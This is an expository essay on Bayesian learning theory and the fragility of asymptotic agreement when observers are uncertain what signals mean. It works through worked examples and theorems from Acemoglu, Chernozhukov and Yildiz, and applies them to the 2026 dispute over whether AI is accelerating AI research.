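# Disagreement That Survives Unlimited Evidence: Bayesian Learning from Disputed Signals of AI Progress

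## Why shared evidence is expected to end disagreement

In November 2026, people who had read the same news about artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed about whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Cotra (2026) concluded that it had in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, while Salvaggio (2026) called the idea speculative in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Both essays discuss METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation of the company that makes the Claude models.

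Such a dispute is hard to reconcile with Bayesian learning theory, the study of how a rational observer revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Its classic theorems predict that people who see the same evidence for long enough will agree, however different their initial beliefs. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that this prediction can fail when observers are uncertain how the evidence arises. How much their result matters depends on how strong the prediction is without that uncertainty.

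### Bayes' rule

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, such as "AI is now greatly speeding up its own development" and "it is not". The state, written θ, is the true answer. Nobody observes the state directly. People observe signals, which are public observations that may bear on the state, such as a survey result or a score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models). An observer's prior is her probability for a state before the signal arrives, and her posterior is her probability afterwards. She needs likelihoods to calculate the posterior from the prior. A likelihood is the probability she assigns to the signal if a given state holds, so it expresses what she takes the signal to mean.

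Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal under A divided by its probability under B. Suppose a company survey reports large productivity gains, and an observer thinks such a report is three times as probable under A as under B. If her prior for A is 0.1, her odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, a posterior of 0.25. A second observer who uses the same ratio but has a prior of 0.9 moves from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, a posterior of about 0.964. They still disagree about the state despite agreeing on how strong the evidence is. A signal that is equally probable under both states has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the state, even if it looks striking.

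### The standard model

The usual model of learning repeats this step for a sequence of signals, each either a or b. Each signal is a with probability p̂ under state A, and b with probability p̂ under state B. Since p̂ is greater than one half, an a favours A and a b favours B. The signals are independent given the state. Both observers know p̂, so they only have to learn the state, θ. This certainty about the likelihoods defines what Acemoglu and colleagues call the standard model.

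Let p̂ be 0.75. Each a then multiplies the odds of A by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each b divides them by 3. One a and one b cancel out, the order makes no difference, and an observer need only keep count of how far a is ahead:

posterior odds = prior odds × (p̂ / (1 − p̂))^(number of a − number of b)

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives the same formula in terms of probabilities. With p̂ = 0.75, a lead of ten multiplies the odds by 3^10 = 59,049.

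| Lead of a over b | Multiplier on the odds of A | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 | Posterior from a prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.964 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.9998 | 0.999998 |

In state A, three in four signals are a on average, so signal a will lead signal b by ten after about twenty signals, with fifteen of a and five of b. By then, two people whose probabilities began 0.8 apart are less than 0.0002 apart.

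The believer's odds are still 81 times the sceptic's (531,441 to 1 compared with 6,561 to 1), as they were before the evidence. The two agree only because both sets of odds have grown so large that a factor of 81 makes little difference to their probabilities. So agreement depends on a likelihood ratio that keeps growing without limit.

Weak signals delay this but don't prevent it. With p̂ = 0.51, the same multiplier needs a lead of about 275, which takes roughly 13,700 signals instead of twenty. The lead keeps growing because the share of a-signals settles at a long-run frequency, written ρ, which is p̂ under state A and 1 − p̂ under state B. Because these frequencies differ, unlimited data would identify the true state. In the standard model, this property, called identification, ensures that each observer is certain of eventually learning the true state (asymptotic learning) and that both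 are certain their posteriors will eventually coincide (asymptotic agreement). Acemoglu and colleagues define both in terms of what the observers believe before any data arrive, to avoid taking a position on which probabilities are objectively correct.

### Savage's theorem and the expectation of agreement

The worked example is a special case of an older result. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who assigns nonzero probability to the truth will eventually learn it, as long as the signals are informative about it. Two people who meet these conditions will therefore eventually agree.

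An observer whose prior for A is exactly 0 has odds of 0, and multiplying them by 59,049 still gives 0. The mathematician Joseph Doob had proved a more general theorem in 1949 that also covers states that can take any value on a scale, such as the bias of a coin. As Liang presents it, the theorem requires that no two states produce the same distribution of signals, a condition called identification, and allows learning to fail only at states that together have zero probability under the observer's prior. Liang warns that this exception is less harmless than it seems. Somebody who is certain that a quantity equals 0 will never learn that it equals anything else, yet the theorem still holds trivially for that person because all the other values together have zero prior probability.

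Even before seeing any evidence, observers in this setting also expect the gap between their beliefs to narrow. Liang reproduces this 2021 result by Kartik, Lee and Suen, which can be checked using a single signal with p̂ = 0.75. The sceptic, at 0.1, thinks an a-signal has probability 0.3 and a b-signal 0.7. An a would raise the believer from 0.9 to 0.964, and a b would lower him to 0.75, so she expects him to end at about 0.81 on average. By the same arithmetic, the believer expects her to rise from 0.1 to about 0.19. Each expects their own belief to stay the same on average, and so expects the disagreement to shrink because the other person's belief will move.

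### Agreeing on predictions is not agreeing on the state

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different kind of convergence in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the full theorem. If two observers with different priors agree on which events are possible and watch the same stream of data, they eventually give nearly the same probability to every future event, including events that concern the whole future of the stream. Without that agreement, their forecasts may never converge. If one observer is certain that a coin lands heads half the time and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time, each has ruled out the long-run frequency that the other expects, and no number of tosses will make their forecasts agree.

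In a simulation from the lecture, a sceptic initially expects a coin to land heads one time in nine, and an optimist expects heads eight times in nine. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01. The largest difference in the probabilities they give to any future event has fallen more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23.

People can agree about future signals and still disagree about the state. This is hard to see with a coin, because people want to know the coin's bias, which is itself the long-run frequency of heads. It is also hard to see in the standard model, where anyone who knows that ρ is 0.75 knows that the state is A. For most questions, though, the state is something other than a frequency of signals. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that economists who assess a policy want to know what it will do, and that the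 share of future studies reporting an effect matters to them only as evidence of that. Similarly, two observers of AI could agree that 75 of the next 100 company surveys will report large gains but disagree about θ, if either state might produce those results. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds in that case, but it guarantees agreement only about future signals.

### The common-prior assumption

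Economists have relied heavily on these results. Most of their models of games and markets assume a common prior: the players may hold different private information, but they all had the same probabilities before receiving it. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", even if they have different private information. If their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the posteriors are equal. Blackwell and Dubins instead let the priors differ and make the information public.

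*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), a working paper that preceded their 2016 article, describes learning as the most common justification for assuming that people's priors differ little. The posterior from one problem becomes the prior for the next, so two people who started at 0.1 and 0.9 and then saw the same twenty signals can enter the next problem with nearly the same prior. But the paper also observes that specialists on the same topic disagree persistently, as do people who share experiences but have different religions. Anyone who takes the classic theorems as a description of real learning has to conclude that one side missed part of the data, reasoned badly, or ruled out the truth in advance.

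### What "speeding up" means in the AI dispute

This applies to the AI dispute only if the observers have the same state in mind, and talk of AI "speeding up" research conflates two quantities. One is the labour speedup, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) explains that this is a demanding standard, since a fourfold labour speedup is worth as much as having employees do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

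The progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. For example, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

The progress speedup is smaller than the labour speedup because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff do not increase. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that a labour speedup of 2.83 would mean a progress speedup of about 1.77. Redwood Research's best guess was that a progress speedup of 1.75 would take a labour speedup of 4. Cotra roughly estimates that, to double the pace of progress, AI would at first have to make researchers four to nine times faster, and perhaps ten times faster by late 2026, because new ideas become harder to find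 as the easy ones run out. These conversions are far from settled, but on any of them, a person who takes "twice as fast" to refer to staff is imagining a much smaller change than a person who takes it to refer to progress.

"Recursive self-improvement" causes similar trouble. Here it means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Companies have used the phrase both more strictly and more loosely. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and that the company said it had not reached that point. In The News International's *Google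 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in its gains, but there the term covers AI that merely assists scientists in building the next model. The two companies' statements are compatible, so an observer who thought they conflicted would be mistaking a difference in vocabulary for a difference about θ.

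A usable definition of state A therefore needs a threshold and a cause. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra summarises it, requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research, not extra computing power, must plausibly account for the difference. The standard model would also require a counterpart to p̂ = 0.75 that every observer knows and accepts, which for AI would be the probability of a very positive company survey, or of a sudden jump in a benchmark score, under A and under B. Nobody has such a number. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence, wrote that much of what Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations".

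## How doubt about what a signal means leaves the answer undetermined

In the standard model, unlimited data settle a dispute because everyone knows how often each signal appears under each state. In a small example from the 2006 working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, two observers lack this knowledge. They think the long-run frequency of a-signals is either 0.7 or 0.3. Both frequencies are possible under both states, but the observers consider 0.7 more probable under A and 0.3 more probable under B.

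Suppose both observers give the frequency 0.7 a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. They watch thousands of signals, about 70% of which are a, until neither has any doubt that ρ is 0.7. That frequency is four times as probable under A as under B, so the odds of A have risen by a factor of four. A sceptic with a prior of 0.1 for A has moved to 0.31, and a believer with a prior of 0.9 has moved to 0.97. More signals would not change these probabilities, because they would only confirm that ρ is 0.7, which both observers already know.

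Identification fails here because the same frequency can arise under either state. Suppose the a-signals are company surveys that report large productivity gains. Seven in ten surveys might be positive because AI is greatly speeding up its own development, or because companies tend to publish flattering surveys either way. Collecting more surveys measures the positive share more precisely but doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

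### What an observer believes in the limit

The 2016 article proves a general version of this for any finite number of states and signals, but two of each are enough to show how it works. For each state, an observer has a probability density over the possible frequencies of a-signals, which is a curve that is higher around more probable frequencies. Let f_A(p) and f_B(p) be the heights at frequency p of the observer's curves for states A and B.

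In the standard model, each curve is a single spike, at 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B in the earlier example. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume full support, meaning both curves are continuous, finite and above zero at every frequency from 0 to 1. An observer may think some frequencies extremely improbable under a given state but rules none out. The two observers know each other's priors and densities, so neither has private information.

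Suppose that r of the first n signals are a. If the observer knew that the frequency was p, the probability of the sequence would be p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r). She doesn't know p, so she averages this quantity over all the values that p might have, using her density as the weight:

P(signals | A) = ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n − r) f_A(p) dp

P(signals | B) = ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n − r) f_B(p) dp

The factor p^r (1 − p)^(n − r) is the same in both lines. It is largest at p = r/n, the share of a-signals so far, and its peak narrows as n grows. When three quarters of the signals are a, the peak has a standard deviation of about 0.09 after 20 signals and about 0.004 after 10,000. With that much data, only the part of each density very close to 0.75 makes any difference to the integrals. Their ratio therefore approaches the ratio of the two heights at the long-run frequency, which gives

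limiting posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

This is Lemma 1 of the 2016 article, rewritten in terms of odds. The number of signals doesn't appear in it because sampling noise vanishes as the data accumulate. The article points out that seeing the whole infinite sequence is equivalent to seeing a single signal, the number ρ. This is why unlimited data can have a limited effect. In the standard model, the likelihood ratio grows as a's lead over b grows, whereas here the data amount in the limit to one observation with one likelihood ratio.

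Let the densities be f_A(p) = 0.5 + p and f_B(p) = 1.5 − p, so that high frequencies are more probable under A and low ones under B. At ρ = 0.75, f_A is 1.25 and f_B is 0.75, a ratio of 5/3. The table compares this ratio with the standard model's when three quarters of the signals are a.

| Number of signals | Multiplier on the odds of A, standard model | Multiplier with these densities | Sceptic's posterior (prior 0.1) | Believer's posterior (prior 0.9) |
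|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.135 | 0.926 |
| 20 | 59,049 | 1.59 | 0.150 | 0.935 |
| 100 | about 7 × 10^23 | 1.65 | 0.155 | 0.937 |
| Unlimited | grows without limit | 1.67 | 0.156 | 0.938 |

The two posterior columns come from the uncertain densities. The posteriors move mostly within the first twenty signals, and the gap between sceptic and believer barely changes after that.

Lemma 1 implies that asymptotic learning and asymptotic agreement both fail. Learning fails because both densities are finite and above zero, so their ratio can't be zero or infinite and no observer ever becomes certain of the state. Agreement fails because two observers end with equal posteriors only if the products of their prior odds and their density ratios happen to be equal. Observers with the same densities but different priors can't end with equal posriors, and they know this from the start. After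 they have seen all the signals, their posteriors are common knowledge but still differ. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, which requires a common prior.

Shared evidence can even increase disagreement. Suppose two observers both start at 0.5, and at the observed frequency one has a ratio of 4 and the other a ratio of 1. The first moves to 0.8 and the second stays at 0.5. In their working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if two observers' ratios differ by at least some fixed amount at every frequency, their disagreement is certain to grow for some range of priors.

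Full support guarantees some lasting disagreement, but the disagreement can be small. If the ratio at the observed frequency were 1,000, the sceptic would finish at 0.991 and the believer at 0.9999, which for most purposes is agreement. However, even people who are nearly sure what the signals mean can end up far from agreement.

### Same forecasts, different answers

The sceptic and the believer in the table assign the same probabilities to future signals, consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Both have learned that ρ is 0.75, and knowing the state would not improve their forecasts, because the state affects the signals only through their frequency. Neither can therefore win the argument by pointing to a forecast that the other got wrong.

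In the standard model, forecasts can stay wrong indefinitely, which full support prevents. Suppose an observer is certain that ρ is 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B, and that 600 of the first 1,000 signals are a. She considers a long-run frequency of 0.6 impossible, but any share can occur by chance in a finite sample, so Bayes' rule still gives her an answer. Signal a leads by 200, which multiplies the odds of A by about 10^95. She is now almost certain of A, even though 600 is about eleven standard deviations below the 750 a-signals expected under A. She attributes the shortfall to chance and expects 750 of the next 1,000 signals to be a. She will keep expecting 0.75 however long the frequency stays at 0.6.

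Liang describes a more extreme case in which every signal is a. With p̂ = 0.75, fifty a-signals in a row have a probability of less than one in a million under A and a far smaller one under B. The observer becomes surer of A with each signal, even as the sequence becomes less credible under her own model. Acemoglu and colleagues regard this as the weak point of the classic agreement result. The result depends on observers who treat a very improbable frequency as impossible and so never reconsider their model when that frequency occurs. In the first case, an observer with full support would conclude that ρ is 0.6 and then ask how probable that frequency is under each state.

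An observer may not know even which way a signal points. Some of a can be evidence for A, yet much more of it can make A less probable. The article gives two examples. In one, a university president has to decide whether to promote a candidate from a department she knows little about. The department's chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt the chair's description of the journal. In the other, inspectors are looking for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if they find it everywhere in the country, they will suspect that the instruments are faulty, or are reacting to another compound or to the local geography.

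In terms of Lemma 1, f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ) can rise and then fall as ρ increases. These thought experiments involve extreme frequencies, so they don't measure how much doubt people have about ordinary evidence. But they make it hard to defend the assumption that a sensible observer has no doubt at all, and Lemma 1 requires only some doubt.

### An illustration: Anna, Ben and an unknown bias

The next example, which is invented, replaces the two states with a quantity, the true speedup that AI gives to researchers. Many companies report a speedup, and each report is the sum of the true speedup, a bias shared by all the reports, and independent noise. Speedups are measured in base-2 logarithms, so 0 means no speedup, 1 means twofold and 2 means fourfold. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which lets the bias and noise be added to the true speedup.

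Anna and Ben both initially expect a true speedup of 0.5, or about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They differ only about the bias. Anna thinks the reports are roughly honest, so she expects a bias of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Ben thinks companies exaggerate about twofold, so he expects a bias of 1, but he is less sure, with a standard deviation of 0.5. All these beliefs are normally distributed.

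The reports average 2, a fourfold speedup. With enough of them the noise averages out, and both observers know that the true speedup and the bias add up to 2. They then have to decide how much of the 2 is speedup. Each compares the total with the total they expected and divides the surprise between speedup and bias in proportion to the variance, the square of the standard deviation, that they gave to each:

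- Anna expected a total of 0.5, so her surprise is 1.5. Her variances are 0.25 for the speedup and 0.0625 for the bias, so four fifths of the surprise, or 1.2, goes to the speedup. She ends at 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, which is about 3.2 times.
- Ben expected a total of 1.5, so his surprise is 0.5. His variances are equal, so half of the surprise goes to the speedup. He ends at 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is about 1.7 times.

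The next table shows how they reach that point if the noise in a single report has a standard deviation of 1 and the average is 2 at every stage.

| Number of reports | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate | Gap in base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 0 |
| 1 | 1.72 times | 1.50 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.66 times | 1.63 times | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3.17 times | 1.68 times | 0.92 |
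| Unlimited | 3.25 times | 1.68 times | 0.95 |

Anna and Ben agreed about the speedup before the first report arrived, but the reports create a gap between their estimates that never closes. Even with unlimited reports, Anna's 95% range for the true speedup is still about 2.4 to 4.4 times, and Ben's is about 1.0 to 2.7 times. Both expect the next hundred reports to average a fourfold speedup.

Nobody can judge the bias from these reports without already having an opinion about the speedup. Ben expected a total of 1.5 and Anna expected 0.5, but both initially expected a low speedup. A third person who shared their initial beliefs about the speedup, and thought their views of the bias equally credible, would find the reports about 22 times as probable on Ben's view as on Anna's. If the third person had instead expected a fourfold speedup, with the same standard deviation, the same reports would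 be about 3.4 times as probable on Anna's view as on Ben's.

A reader who takes the reports at face value becomes certain of a fourfold speedup only because they are already certain that the bias is exactly 0. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) criticises the same habit in statistics, where researchers often analyse observational data as though they came from a designed experiment. The resulting conventional intervals are equivalent to those of a Bayesian who is certain of the biases, and they quickly become less reliable as the real biases move away from the assumed values.

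### Partially identified models

Statisticians and economists call models like Anna's and Ben's partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data would leave more than one possible value for the quantity of interest. Bayesians can still work with such a model, since a prior over all the unknowns always yields a posterior. But as Poirier (1998) points out in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, some quantities have identical prior and posterior distributions because the data are uninformative about them.

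The reports don't change Anna's belief about the true speedup minus four fifths of the total (speedup plus bias). She expects this quantity to be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 before any reports and 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1 after unlimited reports, with the same standard deviation. For Ben, the corresponding quantity is the speedup minus half of the total, which he expects to be −0.25 both before and after. Both learn the total from the reports, but how they divide it between speedup and bias depends on their prior beliefs.

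*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states the general rule for unknowns that can be separated into a part that the data reveal and a part that affects the data only through the revealed part. No dataset changes an observer's beliefs about the hidden part given the revealed part. The paper adds that the revealed part may limit the hidden part's possible values. For instance, if Anna and Ben were both sure that companies never understate their gains, an average report of fourfold would show them that the true speedup is at most fourfold. They could still disagree about where it lies below that ceiling. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about large samples, where the data locate the region of possible values and the prior determines an observer's beliefs within it.

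This makes a Bayesian's range of probable values hard to interpret. With enough data, a Bayesian range and a frequentist confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples) are ordinarily much the same. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives a large-sample approximation to the posterior to analyse how the two differ when identification is only partial. The widths and positions of Anna's and Ben's ranges depend on opinions about bias that the data cannot check, yet either range could pass for a finding from unlimited data.

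The problem is routine in macroeconomics. To advise a central bank, economists need to know which changes in the economy its decisions caused, but several causal accounts can fit the same statistics equally well. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes how economists rule out some accounts using restrictions from economic theory, such as that a certain effect must be positive. The data are equally likely under all the remaining accounts, so no amount of data changes an economist's relative beliefs about them.

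*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2025) shows that partial identification is necessary for Bayesians who see the same evidence to move towards opposite extremes and stay there. Unless at least one other state produces exactly the same signals as the true one, Doob's theorem implies that everyone converges to the truth. Danenberg treats the observers in the 2016 article as facing a two-dimensional question, the state and the meaning of the signals, and diverging on one dimension. The same result can also occur without doubt about meaning. In Danenberg's example, two people are uncertain whether the best policy is liberal or conservative on each of two issues. One gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on each issue, and the other gives it 3/8. They then learn that both issues have the same answer, without learning which. The person at 5/8 moves to 3/4 on both issues, and the person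 at 3/8 moves to 1/4. Both understand the signal perfectly, but they learn from it only how the two issues are connected.

People who start with identical beliefs about everything can also end up disagreeing if they hear the evidence second-hand. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study a listener who receives messages that have passed through a long chain of people. Each person may change a message of 1 to a 0, or a 0 to a 1, by mistake or on purpose. The error rates needn't be high for this to matter. The paper cites an online meme with more than 470,000 reposts and a mutation rate of about 11%.

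Under their formula, a small doubt about the error rates is enough to hide the true state. Suppose that each message passes through twenty steps and has a 10% chance of flipping at each one, whether it is a 0 or a 1. With unlimited sources, 50.6% of the messages that arrive will be 1 if the true state is 1, and 49.4% if it is 0. A listener who knows the error rates exactly can tell these apart. But if 0 flips to 1 at a rate of 10.45% while 1 still flips to 0 at 10%, then 50.6% of the messages will be 1 even though the true state is 0. A listener who can't distinguish 10% from 10.45% can't tell which state holds. Jackson and colleagues prove that any such uncertainty about the balance of errors, however slight, prevents a listener from learning anything as the chain gets longer, no matter how fast the number of sources grows. Listeners near the sources can still learn the state. So a health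 scientist who works close to the original research and a member of the public many steps away can start from the same beliefs, reason correctly and still disagree permanently.

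## Why a vanishingly small doubt can be enough

The observers in the examples so far had a great deal of doubt about what the signals mean. Observers who are almost sure seem much closer to the standard model. Suppose two observers each put 99% of their probability on frequencies within half a percentage point of 0.75 under state A, and within half a point of 0.25 under state B. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that each will expect to learn the true state, but that their beliefs may still end up far apart. The researchers call asymptotic agreement fragile because an arbitrarily small doubt about the likelihoods can destroy it.

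### Each observer still expects to learn the truth

"Almost sure" can be made precise with a sequence of models in which the doubt shrinks step by step. Every model has full support, but from one to the next each density gathers more tightly around the single frequency that the observer would be certain of in the standard model. The question is whether the standard model's results still nearly hold in models very close to it.

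Theorem 1 of the 2016 article shows that learning is robust to a small doubt for any observer who expects a different signal frequency under each state. As the doubt shrinks, the probability she assigns to becoming almost certain of the true state approaches 1.

A small doubt leaves an observer confident that she will learn the state, however she distributes that doubt. Suppose the state is A, and she expects a frequency near 0.75 under A and near 0.25 under B. She can fail to learn A in two ways. The frequency may land far from 0.75, which becomes improbable as the doubt shrinks. Or it may land at a point near 0.75 where her density for B is not negligible beside her density for A, say at least a hundredth as high. The total probability of such points under A is at most 100 times their probability under B. Since she expects a frequency near 0.25 under B, their probability under B shrinks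 towards 0 with the doubt, and so does 100 times that probability. The same argument works for a thousandth or any smaller fraction.

### Two observers who are almost sure

The article's main example has two states (A and B), two signals (a and b) and two observers, here called Clara and Omar. For illustration, Clara's prior for A is 2/3 and Omar's is 1/3. Both think that a signal usually matches the state (a under A, b under B), Clara about 75% of the time and Omar about 77%.

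Their doubt has two parts, measured by ε and λ. With probability ε the signals are worthless, and the long-run frequency may then be anything from 0 to 1, with no value more probable than another under either state. Otherwise the signals work, and the share that match the state lies in a band of width λ around the expected value. Let ε and λ both be 0.01. Under A, Clara spreads 0.99 of her probability evenly over frequencies from 0.745 to 0.755 and the other 0.01 evenly over the whole range. The height of her density is therefore

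inside the band: ε + (1 − ε)/λ = 0.01 + 0.99/0.01 = 99.01

outside the band: ε = 0.01

Under B, her band runs from 0.245 to 0.255. Omar's runs from 0.765 to 0.775 under A and from 0.225 to 0.235 under B.

Suppose that unlimited signals show a frequency of 0.75. By Lemma 1, only the heights of the densities at 0.75 matter. Clara's density there is 99.01 under A and 0.01 under B, which multiplies her odds of A by about 9,900. Her odds rise from 2 to 1 to about 19,800 to 1, a posterior of 0.99995. The frequency lies outside both of Omar's bands, so his density is 0.01 under both A and B, and his probability of A stays at 1/3.

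Omar concludes that the signals are uninformative and goes back to his prior, even though the observed frequency of 0.75 is close to the 0.77 he expected. With unlimited data, sampling noise cannot explain the shortfall. If the signals worked as he thought, the frequency would be within 0.005 of 0.77 or of 0.23. An observer in the standard model who was certain of 0.77 would attribute the shortfall to chance and become sure of A.

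| Long-run frequency of a | Clara's posterior for A | Omar's posterior for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.99995 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.77 | 0.667 | 0.9998 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.23 | 0.667 | 0.00005 | 0.667 |
| Outside all four bands | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At every frequency, at least one of them learns nothing. The smallest gap in the table is 0.3331 before rounding, and it rises to exactly 1/3 as ε and λ go to 0. They can't get closer than that at any frequency, however much data they collect.

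They can work out in advance how far apart they will probably be. Clara gives A a probability of 2/3, and under A she expects a frequency near 0.75 and a gap of 2/3. She gives B a probability of 1/3, and under B she expects a frequency near 0.25 and a gap of 1/3. Her expected gap is therefore about

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

Omar expects frequencies near 0.77 or 0.23 instead, but he also arrives at 5/9. They start 1/3 apart, and each expects the evidence to move them further apart.

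This disagreement doesn't require different priors. If both had started at 1/2, each would be almost certain that their own belief would end near 0 or 1 while the other's stayed at 1/2, leaving a lasting gap of about 1/2.

Less doubt doesn't help Clara and Omar agree either. In the next table, ε and λ shrink together, and so does the difference between the shares of matching signals that the two expect.

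| ε and λ | Clara expects | Omar expects | Probability each gives to learning the state | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.553 |
| 0.001 | 0.759 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.5553 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7599 | 0.7601 | 0.9999 | 0.5555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Approaching 1 | Approaching 5/9 |

In the third row, Clara and Omar differ by 0.02 percentage points about how often the signals match the state, and both are 99.99% sure they know what the signals mean. The expected gap keeps rising towards 5/9 as the doubt shrinks, and the gap drops to 0 only when the doubt is exactly zero.

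### Confidence in the other person's learning

For Clara to expect agreement, she must expect both herself and Omar to learn the state. Theorem 1 guarantees only that she expects to learn it herself. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the whole result to her weak confidence that Omar will learn it.

Clara's confidence about herself and her confidence about Omar both concern the frequencies she thinks likely. One of her densities is very high there, but his are close to 0 under both states because he expected something else. Bayes' rule uses the ratio of his two densities, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be anything. The ratio is 1 whether both densities are 0.01 or 0.0001. Reducing his doubt makes both numbers smaller but places no limit on their ratio. Two observers can therefore hold nearly identical beliefs about the signals, giving nearly the same probability to any sizeable range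 of frequencies, and still react quite differently to the exact frequency that occurs.

In a 2008 draft of the article, Acemoglu and colleagues describe the issue as how people respond to surprise. Clara trusts her own view of the signals, so she expects the frequency to fit it. Omar has a different view, so she expects the frequency to surprise him. Whether she expects them to agree eventually depends on how she thinks he will respond. If he treats the surprise as a minor error in his view, he will still learn the state, but if he abandons his view, he won't.

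Clara gave probability 0.99 to the two narrow bands where the frequency could fall if her view of the signals was correct, and it fell in one of them. An outsider would probably take that as a point in favour of her view, and so of A. Omar regards it as luck, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their 2006 working paper that observers do not change their beliefs just because somebody else's differ. The assumption suits the paper's purpose, which is to find out whether shared evidence alone produces agreement. In an actual dispute, people who respect each other's track records can use them to converge, which Clara and Omar cannot do.

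### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 extends the example to every standard model with finitely many states and signals, including models in which both observers expect exactly the same frequencies. In each model, adding an arbitrarily small doubt in the right way leaves both observers almost certain that their posteriors will differ by more than some fixed amount. If their priors also differ, the gap exceeds a fixed amount at every long-run frequency.

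The proof builds such a doubt in the same way as the example:

1. For each observer and each state, choose a centre close to the frequency that the observer expects in the standard model. Make all the centres different, even where the observers expect the same frequency. Let m count the steps in the sequence of models. As m grows, the centres approach their standard values, but the distance between any two of them always exceeds some constant divided by m.
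2. Draw a region around each centre with a radius of one third of that minimum distance, so that no two regions overlap.
3. Set each density to 1/m outside its own region and put the rest of the probability inside. Each observer then gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/m to a frequency in the region for the true state.
4. Suppose the frequency lands in Clara's region for A. Her density for A is very high there and her density for every other state is 1/m, so she becomes almost certain of A. All of Omar's densities equal 1/m there, so all his likelihood ratios are 1 and he keeps his prior.

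The gap is then close to 1 minus Omar's prior for A. It doesn't depend on m, so it stays the same as the doubt shrinks to zero. If the frequency lands outside all the regions, both observers keep their priors, and the original gap remains. The choice of different centres makes the theorem hold for every standard model. The difference between the observers can shrink to zero along with the doubt, as long as it stays larger than the width of the regions.

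### The doubt and the difference are both necessary

Neither ingredient of the example causes lasting disagreement alone. Suppose Clara and Omar had no doubt at all but still expected different shares of matching signals, 0.75 for Clara and 0.77 for Omar. They would eventually agree, because both would become sure of A whenever a-signals were in the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this in their working paper for any two such shares above one half.

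Now suppose Clara and Omar had the same doubt as before (ε = λ = 0.01) but both expected 0.75. Both would become almost sure of the true state at the frequency they expected, and they would keep their priors only at frequencies to which both gave a probability of less than 0.01. The expected gap would be about 0.003, compared with 0.553 in the original example. If their bands partly overlapped, the gap would lie between these values. For example, if Clara expected 0.75 and Omar 0.755, half of Clara's band would lie inside Omar's, and her expected gap would be about 0.28.

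So the theorem applies only if Clara and Omar already differ about the signals, even if only slightly, and it doesn't explain where that difference comes from. It may come from their different distances from the original sources. Jackson and colleagues add that discussion may not close the resulting gap, because any noise in the conversation prevents the two people's beliefs from becoming common knowledge.

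### Some small doubt, not every small doubt

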